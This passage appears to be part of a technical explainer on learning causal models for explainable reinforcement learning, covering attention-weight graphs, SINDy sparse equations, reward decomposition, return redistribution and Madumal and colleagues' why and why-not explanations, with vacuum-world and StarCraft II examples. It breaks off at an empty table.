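Suppose an output has two parents among the state variables, with scores of 2 and 0. The denominator is 1 + e² + e⁰ = 1 + 7.39 + 1 = 9.39. The weights are 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 for the first variable, 1/9.39 = 0.11 for the second, and 0.11 for the action. The weights always add up to 1, apart from rounding.

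Training adjusts all the parameters to maximize the log-likelihood of the N stored transitions:

L = Σⱼ (1/N) Σ log P(vⱼ | parents of vⱼ).

The inner sum runs over the transitions and the outer one over the output variables. Suppose the vacuum cleans a dirty cell with probability 0.9 when it sucks, and the decoder gives that outcome probability x. Each such transition contributes 0.9 log x + 0.1 log(1 − x) on average. This is −0.69 at x = 0.5, −0.33 at x = 0.9 and −0.47 at x = 0.99, with its maximum at the true probability, 0.9. The fitted equation therefore describes the randomness of the outcome. Madumal and colleagues' regressions can also return 0.9, but only as an average, so for a real-valued variable they don't show how widely the outcomes spread.

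### From weights to a graph for each action

An explanation of a particular action needs only the arrows that matter under that action. Yu and colleagues obtain them by choosing a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and keeping the parents whose weight exceeds it:

parents of v under action a = {sᵢ : αᵢ > τ}.

With τ = 0.2, the example above keeps the variable with weight 0.79 and drops the one with weight 0.11. Each action produces a different query, which changes the weights and possibly the arrows. Suppose the network for clean1′ gives both clean1 and position a score of 2 under Suck. Both weights are then 0.47, and both arrows stay. If position's score falls to −2 under Right, its weight drops to 0.02, and only the arrow from clean1 remains. The method thus reproduces the action influence model (AIM) of the vacuum world without splitting the data. It also works for throttles, because the network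 can calculate a query for any setting, including one absent from the data.

The keys are fixed after training and the query depends only on the action, so a variable's weight cannot change with the state, even if its effect does. In the vacuum world, position affects clean1′ under Suck only when cell 1 is dirty. Any threshold therefore either includes the arrow when the cell is already clean or leaves it out when the cell is dirty. Similarly, in Build-Marine, building barracks requires a supply depot, so extra money doesn't affect the number of barracks until there is a depot.

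The network can still predict correctly in such cases, because the decoder receives information about both clean1 and position and can learn to ignore position when the cell is clean. Only the weight, the part used in the explanation, cannot represent this dependence.

The size of a weight can also mislead, because the weight multiplies a contribution vector whose length the formulas do not limit. A contribution of length 30 with a weight of 0.11 adds more to the sum than one of length 2 with a weight of 0.79. Comparing one variable's weight across actions is safer, because its contribution vector does not depend on the action. Another difficulty is that the weights share a total of 1. If an output has six equally influential parents, all with a score of 0, each gets a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14, and a threshold of 0.2 removes them all.

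When Yu and colleagues write out the equation for a single action, they leave the dropped parents out of the weighted sum but keep the other weights and the decoder unchanged. In the example with scores 2 and 0, the remaining weights add up to only 0.89. The shortened equation can therefore give different predictions from the full network they trained.

### Equations a person can read

The linear equation for the vacuum failed because it had no term for the combination of clean1 and position. With their product as an additional input, linear regression fits the Suck data exactly:

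clean1′ = clean1 + 0.9 × p − 0.9 × clean1 × p.

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a method from physics, applies this idea systematically. The analyst lists candidate terms, called a library, and the method searches for an equation that uses only a few of them. For a system with three state variables x, y and z and a control input u, *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) gives a library of 34 terms, not counting a constant, ranging from x, y, z and u through products such as xy to zu² and u³.

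In matrix form, the model is Y = Θ(X)Ξ. Each row of Θ(X) contains the values of all the library terms at one recorded step, Y contains the next states, and Ξ contains the coefficients. Least squares alone would give nearly every term some small coefficient. SINDy therefore usually fits the coefficients, deletes the terms whose coefficients are smaller than a cut-off, and refits the remaining ones, repeating until no more terms drop out.

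Suppose the vacuum's library also includes clean2 and its products, and suction in the records happened to work 91 per cent of the time when cell 2 was clean and 89 per cent when it was dirty. The fit would then give p × clean2 a coefficient of about 0.02. A cut-off of 0.1 removes that term, and the next fit gives p a coefficient of about 0.9.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (Arora, Castro da Silva and Moss, 2022) used such a model to train reinforcement-learning agents. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) replaced the single model with an ensemble and extended the approach to rewards and policies. Its main example is a cart on a rail with a pole hanging from it. The agent pushes the cart left or right 100 times a second and has to swing the pole up and balance it. The observed variables are the cart's position x and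 velocity ẋ, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle θ, and its speed of rotation θ̇, and the push is u.

For each variable, they fit an equation of the form f(state) + g(state) × u, where f and g are polynomials of degree two. That makes about 40 candidate terms per equation. The 2024 preprint prints all five fitted equations, including these two:

- x at the next step = 1.000x + 0.010ẋ
- θ̇ at the next step = 1.000θ̇ + 0.148 sin θ + 0.005xu − 0.142u cos θ − 0.007x²u + 0.004xu cos θ

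The first equation gives the new position as the old position plus the velocity times the step length, a hundredth of a second. It has no term for the push, because a push changes the velocity first and the position only one step later. In the equation for θ̇, the term 0.148 sin θ represents gravity, which pulls a leaning pole further over. The term −0.142u cos θ means that a push turns the pole most when it is vertical and not at all when it is horizontal. Yu and colleagues' weights cannot represent an influence that depends on the state in this way.

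A reader can also find probable mistakes in the second equation. Three of its terms make the effect of a push depend on the cart's position on the rail, although a cart and pole should behave the same way everywhere along it. Zolman and colleagues say their library cannot fully represent the true dynamics, because the cart's motion leads to equations with fractions. The three terms may partly compensate for this.

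Two of these terms also have coefficients below the 0.007 cut-off. This may be because Zolman and colleagues fit 20 models and report the median of each coefficient. If ten models drop a term and ten keep it, the median is halfway between zero and the smallest kept coefficient. The small coefficients could therefore mean that half the models kept these two terms, which physics gives no reason to include.

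Another weakness of the cut-off is that it depends on the units and the length of a step. The coefficient of ẋ in the first equation is 0.010 only because each step lasts 0.01 seconds. If the agent acted twice as often, the coefficient would be 0.005. A cut-off of 0.007 would then delete the term and leave an equation in which the cart never moves. Someone would notice this error in a cart, but might miss a similar one in a less familiar system.

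Redundant terms also make equations harder to read. In the fitted equation for the cart's velocity, the effect of the push is 0.063u + 0.032u cos² θ + 0.030u sin² θ. Since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, this simplifies to 0.093u + 0.002u cos² θ. The pole's angle therefore makes almost no difference, though it appears to matter a good deal in the unsimplified equation.

### How SINDy-RL collects its data

Zolman and colleagues start by fitting the ensemble to 8,000 steps of random pushes, or 80 seconds of experience. The agent then trains inside the fitted model with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. After a number of updates, it acts in the real environment for another 1,000 steps, the program refits the equations to the enlarged data, and training continues. The additional data is needed because random pushes rarely bring the pole near the upright position, so the early models are inaccurate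 there. The program also discards the agent's older experience as new experience arrives, so that the learned policy's usual behavior doesn't dominate the data.

Polynomial models can reach enormous values over a long simulation. The program therefore ends a simulated episode when a variable leaves a set range, such as 5 units either side of the centre for the cart. It also rescales the simulated sine and cosine after every step so that they still describe an angle. Both corrections use knowledge that is not in the printed equations, so those equations are not quite the whole model.

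The spread of the ensemble shows where the model is unreliable. If Θ(state) is the row of library terms for one state and ξ is the column of coefficients for one variable, the variance of the prediction is

Θ(state) Cov(ξ) Θ(state)ᵀ.

This value is large in states where the 20 models disagree, which are mostly states with little data. It measures uncertainty about the coefficients, not randomness in the environment.

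Zolman and colleagues also fit polynomials to the reward, when the agent's observations do not determine it directly, and to the trained policy. For the policy, they simulate trajectories in the fitted model, add some noise to the states, record the neural network's average action in each state, and fit a cubic polynomial to these pairs. For the cart and pole, this surrogate policy has at most 55 coefficients, while the network has 4,674 parameters. They call even the full set of 55 significantly more interpretable, but they also report that the fitted policies were not sparse, and few people could work out from a sum of 55 terms why the policy pushes the cart as it does.

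### Comparing the methods

| | Regression per action | Attention network | Sparse polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the arrows | an expert | independence tests, then a threshold on the weights | the terms left after the cut-off |
| Actions | a short list | discrete or continuous | numerical |
| Possible equations | depends on the regressor | almost any function of the parents | sums of library terms |
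| Randomness in outcomes | not modelled | a distribution for each variable | not modelled |
| What a reader can inspect | coefficients or branches, unless the regressor is a neural network | one weight per parent and action | the whole equation |

The sparse polynomial is the easiest of the three to check, provided that the library suits the environment. It suits the vacuum world well. If u is 1 for Suck and 0 for the other actions, a single equation covers all three:

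clean1′ = clean1 + 0.9 × u × p × (1 − clean1).

Position has an effect only if u is 1 and clean1 is 0, so the equation shows both how the actions differ and how their effects depend on the state. It also replaces three separate regressions.

Fitting sparse equations takes little data when the library contains the right terms. Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Less*, fitted SINDy models to 75 interactions in Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and to 1,000 in LunarLander. Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, prove limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning such a model, but they assume that the true dynamics are sparse in the library's terms.

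That assumption is plausible for carts and spacecraft but less so for strategy games. The rule that barracks need at least one supply depot is a sudden step, which a decision tree represents with one split and a polynomial can only approximate. The library of polynomial terms also grows quickly with the number of variables. Up to degree two, it has 55 terms for nine variables, including the constant, and 5,151 for 100. Zolman and colleagues name both abrupt changes and high-dimensional states as difficulties for their method. Yu and colleagues' network handles abrupt changes better because its decoder can learn them, but a reader checking what it has learned about barracks has only a weight for each parent.

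## Learning the reward process

The transition equations can show that going Right puts the vacuum where it can clean cell 2, but the model needs an equation for the reward to explain why that is worth doing. In most work on causal explanation, a person writes all or most of this equation. Learning it is necessary when nobody can write down what earns the reward, or when the agent gets only one score at the end of a long episode.

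### Rewards that a person supplies

In an action influence model, the rewards are the end nodes of the graph. Madumal and colleagues consider a reward a poor explanation because it is merely a number, so they treat the variables just before it as the agent's goals. In the vacuum world, these would include the cleanliness of both cells but also "blocked", because an arrow shows only that a variable affects the reward, not whether it raises or lowers the reward.

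The StarCraft II example departs from this definition. Its chains end in the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, and those numbers are given as the goal in the explanations. Under the definition, the goal would be the variable before them, the number of units the agent has. The graph also doesn't show how many points a destroyed building is worth compared with a destroyed unit.

Yu and colleagues write the reward as a sum of components,

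R(δ) = r₁(δ) + r₂(δ) + … + rₙ(δ),

where δ is one transition: the state, the action, the outcome variables and the next state. The user defines each component as a formula. If part of the reward is unknown, the user adds an outcome variable for it, sets the component equal to that variable, and lets the model learn to predict it like any other variable. Their test environments needed little of this.

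| Environment | Components with a formula from the user | Outcomes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 point per step while the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical | none |
| Build-Marine | 1 point per new marine | none |
| LunarLander | changes in distance, velocity, angle and leg contact | fuel cost, crashing, coming to rest |

Even for a crash, the model learns only to predict whether one happens, and the user sets the penalty. The user therefore supplies much of the reward process in this method. The user also supplies the rule that ends an episode, and in CartPole, where every successful step earns the same reward, this rule and the reward rule together define the whole task. Supplying the reward is reasonable in a simulator, because somebody already wrote the reward function and copying it introduces no new error. But when an explanation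 ends with "and a new marine earns a point," that part only repeats what the user entered.

If the agent observes a reward at every step but nobody has a formula for it, a program can fit one by regression. The result is a reward surrogate, such as the polynomials that Zolman and colleagues use in SINDy-RL. The choice of inputs affects what a surrogate can explain. A regression on the vacuum's state, action and next state can recover the 10 points for each newly clean cell. The best prediction from the state and action alone is 9 for Suck on a dirty cell, because the motor fails one time in ten. Both surrogates predict the same average reward, but the second doesn't show whether the 9 comes from an unreliable motor or a smaller reward per cell.

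### Comparing actions by type of reward

A single reward number also hides trade-offs. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the types of reward separate while the agent learns. For each type c, the agent learns a value Q_c(s, a), which is the discounted sum of future rewards of that type that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The ordinary value of an action is the sum over all types. To explain why the agent prefers a₁ to a₂, they subtract type by type:

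Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

The vacuum's reward can be divided into points for dirt and penalties for collisions. If the vacuum is in cell 1, which is clean, and there is dirt in cell 2, going Left makes it hit the wall and then cross to cell 2 one step later.

| Type of reward | Right | Left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| collisions | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| total | 8.9 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

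Slightly more than half of Right's advantage over Left comes from avoiding the wall. A causal chain from Right through the new position to the dirt is correct but leaves this out. But the table doesn't show where the dirt is or how moving helps, so the two kinds of explanation complement each other.

With many reward types, the full list of differences gets long. Juozapaitis and colleagues pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, then the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if any one of them were removed. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 7 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 7.5, so the explanation includes the advantages of 6 and 3. Without the 3, the disadvantage of 7 alone would outweigh the remaining 6, so the explanation includes the 7 and omits the 0.5.

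The values for the different types have to describe the same future. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), does not ensure this because it learns each type's values as if the agent would act only for that type from then on. In a grid world with gold among cliffs and a treasure that ends the episode, the HRA agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for staying included both the gold and the treasure it could still collect, whereas taking the treasure would have ended the episode without the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and move every type's value towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). They prove that this converges to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table.

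They also divided LunarLander's reward into eight types, which revealed two things that the total value would have concealed. Near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the agent's preferences depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are small rewards that guide learning, here for approaching the pad and slowing down. The agent also estimated large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative, which they traced to an interaction between the optimizer and the way the agent learns from its own estimates.

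The types came from the simulator's code. Erwig, Fern and colleagues have the programmer label them in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead learns the components, and adds a term to the training loss that pushes them apart. Some extra condition is necessary because if r₁ and r₂ add up to the observed reward, so do r₁ + h and r₂ − h for any function h. A person still has to work out what each component means, even when the components are well separated.

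### When the agent sees only a total

In many tasks the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In the extreme case, the agent gets a single score at the end of an episode. Return decomposition divides this total, R, into a reward r̂ₜ for each of the T steps, so that

R = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r̂_T.

The simplest method gives every step an equal share of the episode's total reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the total from the part of the episode seen so far, and gives each step the change in that prediction. If the predicted total rises from 12 to 19 after a step, that step gets a reward of 7. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) fits a reward function for single steps and saves computation by estimating the sum of an episode's predicted rewards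 from a random sample of its steps.

The rewards that RUDDER assigns differ in meaning from the environment's. Suppose an episode lasts two steps, without discounting, and the vacuum goes Right from a clean cell 1 and then sucks up the dirt in cell 2. The environment gives its reward for the cleaning. In the redistribution that Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider optimal, each step's expected reward is the change in the expected total. Going Right raises the expected total by 9 points, so it gets all 9, and Suck gets nothing on average because the policy was already expected to choose it. This helps the agent learn, since the reward comes with the decision that made success likely. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same principle to segments of a language model's reasoning.

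Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a redistribution that is not optimal in this sense leaves the best policies unchanged. Two redistributions can therefore lead to the same behaviour but assign the reward to different steps. This freedom is convenient for training, but an explanation has to specify which kind of reward it refers to. RUDDER's network can also base its prediction on later states and miss the earlier actions that caused them. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes RUDDER as approximating causal structure by fitting a function rather than identifying that structure directly.

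### Return decomposition with a causal graph

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind CausalXRL, try to recover the environment's own rewards and the variables that determine them. Their method, generative return decomposition (GRD), assumes that episodes arise as follows:

- next value of state variable i = f(mᵢ ⊙ sₜ, nᵢ ⊙ aₜ, noise)
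- rₜ = g(m ⊙ sₜ, n ⊙ aₜ, noise)
- R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

The agent observes the states, the actions and R, but none of the individual rewards rₜ. The masks m and n are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry with the state or action. A zero removes a variable from the equation, so the masks represent the arrows of a causal graph.

In GRD's model, the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, and its noise is separate from the noise in the transitions. In the vacuum world, a single motor failure both leaves the cell dirty and prevents the agent from earning the 10 points. GRD could learn that sucking on a dirty cell earns about 9 points on average, but without an arrow from the next state to the reward, it can't represent that the agent earned the points because the cell became clean.

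To learn the masks, the program stores two numbers, ψ₀ and ψ₁, for each possible arrow. The probability that the arrow exists is exp(ψ₀) / (exp(ψ₀) + exp(ψ₁)), or 0.73 if the numbers are 1 and 0. During training, the program switches each arrow on or off at random according to its probability. Afterwards it keeps the arrows that are at least as likely to exist as not. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

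- **Reward loss:** the squared difference between an episode's observed total and the discounted sum of its predicted rewards.
- **Dynamics loss:** the negative log-probability that the transition equations give to the recorded next states.
- **Sparsity loss:** the log-probability of each arrow times a weight λ, which pushes out arrows that don't reduce the other two losses enough.

The agent trains on the predicted rewards while the model is learning them. Its policy receives only the state variables that affect the reward, directly or through other variables. Zhang, Du and colleagues describe this selection as tracing influences back through any number of steps, but their formula goes back only one. The graph therefore shows which variables cannot influence the agent's choices, since the policy never receives those left out of the selection. The transition equations have no other role in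 training the agent.

Zhang, Du and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robot tasks in which the agent received a single reward at the end of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. They report that on all eight tasks GRD learned faster and scored higher than both randomized return decomposition and splitting the reward equally among steps. It scored about 15,000 points on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and about 6,500 on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 6,000. GRD did worse when its policy saw every state variable.

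Ant also allows a partial check of the graph, because only 27 of its 111 state variables are in use. Adding noise to the unused variables did not affect GRD's agent, though it lowered the other agents' scores. All eight action variables had arrows to the reward, which is correct because Ant's reward includes a penalty on the square of each one. The graph contained some false arrows into unused variables, but those variables had no arrows to the reward, so the errors did not harm the policy.

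The results for Swimmer, another of the robots, are harder to interpret. After a million steps, the agent scored 159 with no sparsity weight on arrows from the state to the reward, 262 with a weight of 0.000005, and 158 with a weight ten times larger. Zhang, Du and colleagues suggest that the first model kept redundant variables and the last dropped necessary ones. But at 800,000 steps, the first two models linked nearly the same share of state variables to the reward, 77 and 75 per cent, while the agent scored 170 with the first and 272 with the second, so the number of arrows cannot account for the gap. The models may have kept different arrows, or the difference may be due to chance, since scores varied widely from run to run.

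As evidence that the individual reward predictions are accurate, the paper plots predicted and true rewards in Ant. The curves look close, but the paper doesn't report the error. The agents' scores can't substitute for that measurement, because an agent can learn to perform well from rewards that don't match the environment's.

### What totals can determine

Zhang, Du and colleagues claim that the rewards are identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would single out the true ones. Whether it does depends on how the episodes vary. Suppose a vacuum's owner gives it one score per episode, which depends on how many cells it cleaned and how many times it returned to its charger. In one episode it cleaned two cells and returned once. In another it cleaned one cell and returned three times. Both scored 5. If w₁ and w₂ are the points for each cell and each return, then

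- 2w₁ + w₂ = 5
- w₁ + 3w₂ = 5

and the only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The second episode alone would also fit 5 points per cell and none per return, or half a point per cell and 1.5 per return.

The proof in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution* also writes the total as a weighted sum of features plus noise. It finds the weights by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so gives a single answer even when the data allow many. With a very small penalty, ridge regression on the second episode alone gives weights of about 0.5 and 1.5, which are wrong. The first episode alone would give the correct weights, 2 and 1, but only by luck. The proof therefore also needs the feature totals to vary independently enough across episodes, a condition it does not state.

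Components that always occur together violate this condition. If the vacuum returns to its charger once after every cell it cleans, the feature totals are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. The scores are then 3, 6, 9 and so on, which determine only that w₁ + w₂ = 3, however many episodes there are. Ridge regression would split the points equally, so an explanation based on it would attribute half the reward to the charger, when its true share is a third. The method's faithfulness assumption arguably rules out a perfect overlap like this, but components that nearly always occur together cause much the same problem when data is limited. Competent agents produce many such pairs, because they rarely do the first half of a useful sequence without the second.

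Rare rewards pose a different problem, because noise can hide their effect when few episodes contain them. Suppose each step's reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 independent steps, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32. If an unusual event earns 10 points, comparing 20 episodes that contain it with 20 that don't gives an estimate with a standard error of 10, as large as the effect. If the event happens in one episode out of a hundred, collecting those 20 cases takes about 2,000 episodes. Before then, a sparsity loss may remove the arrow from the event to the reward.

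A learned reward is also reliable only for situations the agent encounters while following its policy. If the vacuum never hits the wall, no total includes the penalty for doing so, and the reward model may predict any value there. If the prediction is too high, the agent tries the wall and discovers the mistake from the low score. But the agent avoids actions whose reward the model underestimates, so those errors can persist, much like the missing arrow from workers to money in Build-Marine. This matters most for "why not" questions, which ask about actions the agent doesn't take.

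Later methods add structure rather than relying on the totals alone. *Latent Reward* (2024) criticizes earlier work for only selecting the relevant parts of the state and uses a language model's knowledge of the task to define several readable measures of performance. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent correlations between the rewards of different steps.

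*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), a health application, divides a weekly reward among 12 decisions by fitting a prediction for each decision so that the predictions add up to the weekly reward. It first estimates how much of the activity each action caused, because people's step counts partly reflect their usual habits.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) passes reward backwards along a graph of explanations, from each event to the earlier events that explain it, and keeps the total reward unchanged. This requirement is sensible, but meeting it does little to show that the reward was divided correctly, since each of the wrong weights for the vacuum's second episode also reproduced that episode's score.

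### Inferring a reward from behaviour

All these methods observe some reward, even if it is only a total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers, from the agent's behaviour, a reward that would make that behaviour a good choice. Many rewards always fit the same behaviour, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes all policies equally good.

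Inferring the reward from behaviour alone can mislead, as the vacuum's policy shows. The vacuum leaves any clean cell, so once both cells are clean, it crosses back and forth indefinitely. The true reward function gives no reward for crossing, but an observer who sees only the behaviour could reasonably infer that crossing is rewarded.

The two approaches also give different answers when an agent has learned badly. Suppose training on the true rewards produced a vacuum that never leaves cell 1. A model fitted to observed rewards could still show that cleaning cell 2 earns 10 points, if the training records include an example. A reward function inferred from the vacuum's behaviour might instead assign a higher reward to staying in cell 1. The fitted reward describes what the agent was trained to do, while the inferred reward describes a goal that its behaviour would serve, whether or not anything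 in the agent represents that goal.

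## Turning the fitted model into answers to why and why not

A fitted model predicts what an action leads to, but answering a question about the action also requires choosing the relevant parts of that prediction. Madumal and colleagues give rules for answering "Why action A?" and "Why not action B?", the questions that earlier research on context-aware software found people most want answered.

### From an action to its rewards

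The running example is one moment in a StarCraft II game. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 enemy buildings. It then builds a supply depot. To answer why it did so, a program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows of the action influence model (AIM) until it reaches the rewards. Here the path runs from the number of depots to the number of units, then to the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

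Madumal and colleagues call the result a complete explanation. It has three parts:

- the head, or the variable that the action changes directly (depots = 1);
- the intermediate variables (units = 22);
- the reward variables (enemy units destroyed = 10, enemy buildings destroyed = 7).

All these values describe the current state, so the rule for "why" questions uses only the graph and the state, not the fitted equations. This is a serious limitation in the vacuum world, where Left and Right have the same arrows and differ only in their equations. If the vacuum is in cell 1, the rule would answer "Why Right?" and "Why Left?" with the same variables and values, although Right leads to cell 2 and Left leads into the wall.

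The chain also depends on actions that the agent has not taken yet. After building a depot, the agent must still train units and attack with them to destroy anything, and the arrow from depots to units applies only when the agent trains units. The definition assumes that the agent will take these actions, whether or not the policy would choose them.

### Keeping the first and last links

A long chain can overwhelm the person who asked. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the head of the chain, the variables directly before the rewards, and the rewards. In a chain that runs from workers through money, barracks and units to enemy losses, it would drop money and barracks. In the depot example, the only intermediate variable comes directly before the rewards, so the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one.

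The reason for this choice comes from psychology. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey by Madumal's co-author Tim Miller, describes psychologist Denis Hilton's causal diagram of a short story about a fatal car accident. The diagram has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people cite only a few of them. Experiments by Leddo and colleagues found that people judged a goal to be a better explanation than a precondition. For "Fred went to the restaurant", they preferred "Fred was hungry" to "Fred had money in his pocket", and they rated the two together higher still.

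Madumal and colleagues follow this pattern, using the end of the chain as the goal and the head as the immediate reason for acting. They cite a 1997 paper by McClure and Hilton for the importance of goals, though its subtitle, "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", suggests that it also covers exceptions.

The research supports naming the goal and adding something to it, but gives less support for dropping the middle of the chain. Fred's money was a precondition of his action, whereas the head of a chain is the action's immediate effect. The goal also does little to distinguish actions in this game, because the chains for depots and barracks both end in enemy losses. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that there are other possible rules for choosing the intermediate variables, such as one based on what the asker already knows.

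### Reporting only the differences

A "why not" question names an alternative, which makes it easier to choose which causes to give. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one names a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. If a program classifies a picture as a crow rather than a magpie, the magpie's white colouring explains the choice. The pictured bird's beak and feathers are among the causes of the answer "crow", but they don't explain why the program didn't choose "magpie", because magpies have them too.

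Miller turns this into a definition for structural causal models. The answer pairs the actual values of some variables with values that would help bring about Q, and each variable's two values must differ. In his example, a program labels an insect a bee and not a fly because it has a stinger and four wings, while a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The answer omits the six legs because both insects have them. Miller also proves that if the answer includes all the differences, changing the cited variables to their alternative values would make Q happen, which gives a useful test of any contrastive explanation.

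Madumal and colleagues adapt the idea to actions:

1. Take the minimally complete explanation of the actual action A, with the current values.
2. Build a counterfactual instantiation for the alternative action B. The variables before B in the graph keep their current values, and the fitted equations simulate the variables after it.
3. Take the minimally complete explanation of B from these simulated values.
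4. Report only what differs between the two explanations, together with the reward variables of A.

The paper's formula for step 4 requires the two explanations to have something in common, which is the opposite of the condition described in the text. Miller's formula has the correct condition, so this is probably a misprint.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule compares the state before A with the simulated state after B. Suppose someone asks why the vacuum in cell 1 went Right and not Left. Its current position is 1, and its position after Left would also be 1. Read literally, the rule finds no difference in position and reports only the collision with the wall. Simulating both actions would show the important difference, since Right puts the vacuum in cell 2. (Whether such a simulation is a true counterfactual is a separate question, which depends on the noise.)

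### One supply depot or three

Madumal and colleagues ask why the StarCraft II agent built a supply depot and not barracks. They answer that the depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer is based on a contrast between one depot and three, but it leaves out both numbers. The last column of this table shows what their definition would require instead.

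| Variable | Current state | Printed counterfactual | Counterfactual by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| workers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| supply depots | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| barracks | 2 | 2 | simulated, about 3 if the equation is accurate |
| units | 22 | 22 | simulated |
| enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 | simulated |
| enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 | simulated |

The printed numbers do not follow from the definition. The alternative action is to build barracks, and its chain runs from barracks to units to enemy losses. Depots are not on that chain, so their number should stay at 1, while the number of barracks should change. The printed version instead changes the number of depots and keeps the number of barracks the same.

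The 3 may come from the equation for the action that the agent did take. Madumal and colleagues refer to the "optimal/maximum value" of the number of depots. Their equation for depots uses only the number of workers, so it would predict how many depots the agent typically has with 12 workers, and 3 is a plausible prediction. They use a similar comparison to predict the agent's next action, finding the equation whose prediction differs most from its variable's current value.

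If this is the source, the contrast makes sense as an answer to "Why a depot?", because the agent has one depot at a stage when it usually has three. But the contrast doesn't depend on the alternative action, so someone who asked "Why not attack?" would get the same two numbers. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, describes the method as finding the differences between the chains for the actual and alternative actions, which matches the definition but not the example.

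The group's later paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, answers the same question using a decision tree that imitates the policy. In that example the agent has 3 barracks, and the tree would select building more if the number were 1.99, or in practice 2 or fewer. This contrast concerns a variable on the right chain. It also passes Miller's test for the tree, because changing the number of barracks changes the tree's output.

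### Simulating the steps that follow

Yu and colleagues deal with the later actions by simulating them. Their causal chain analysis has five steps:

1. Start from the current state and the action in question. The model predicts the most likely next state, the agent's policy chooses the next action, and this continues for H steps. If the steps have already happened, recorded data can replace the simulation.
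2. Unroll the graph over time by making a copy of every state, outcome and reward variable for each step. For each step, draw the arrows that apply under that step's action, using the threshold τ on the influence weights.
3. Find the variables that have no arrow from the action in the full causal graph. The first action cannot affect their values one step later, so remove the first-step arrows into them.
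4. Let the asker choose the rewards of interest, or use all of them.
5. Search the graph and keep every path from the current state to a chosen reward. Together these paths form the causal chain, which the program can show as a picture or put into words.

With the simulation, the chain includes a later action only if the policy would choose it, which the StarCraft II example did not ensure. The simulation also gives the size and timing of each change.

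Step 5 can still miss the main effect of an action. Suppose the vacuum goes Right from a clean cell 1 and then sucks up the dirt in cell 2, and the asker cares only about the points for dirt. The new position should be on the chain, because Suck cleans cell 2 only if the vacuum is there. But Right puts the vacuum in cell 2 wherever it was before, so the new position has no arrow from the current state, and a search that starts from the current state never reaches it. The search finds only a path through the cleanliness of cell 2 at successive steps, which has nothing to do with moving Right. Step 3 doesn't remove this path, because it removes only variables that no action affects, and Suck affects cleanliness.

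Starting the search from both the action and the state would solve this problem, which arises only when an action sets a variable regardless of the current state. In Build-Marine, new depots add to the existing ones, so the number of depots stays on the chain.

For "why not" questions, Yu and colleagues replace the first action with the alternative and simulate the same number of steps. They then compare the two minimally complete explanations and keep the variables that appear in only one or have different values. This avoids comparing one action's starting point with the other's result. They give no worked example, but the vacuum example shows how much the answer can depend on H.

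| Steps simulated | Reward if the vacuum first goes Right | Reward if it first goes Left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

After going Left into the wall, the vacuum crosses to cell 2 on the second step and cleans it on the third. Going Left would therefore only delay the 10 points and lose 1 point for the collision, but the two-step comparison stops before the cleaning and makes the 10 points look lost.

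Simulating only the most likely outcome also hides risks. Suppose an agent avoids an action because it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. The simulation would not include the crash, so the contrast would leave out the agent's reason for avoiding the action.

### The Build-Marine and LunarLander chains

Yu and colleagues' main example answers why the Build-Marine agent built supply depots. The complete explanation lists these changes:

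| Time | Changes |
|---|---|
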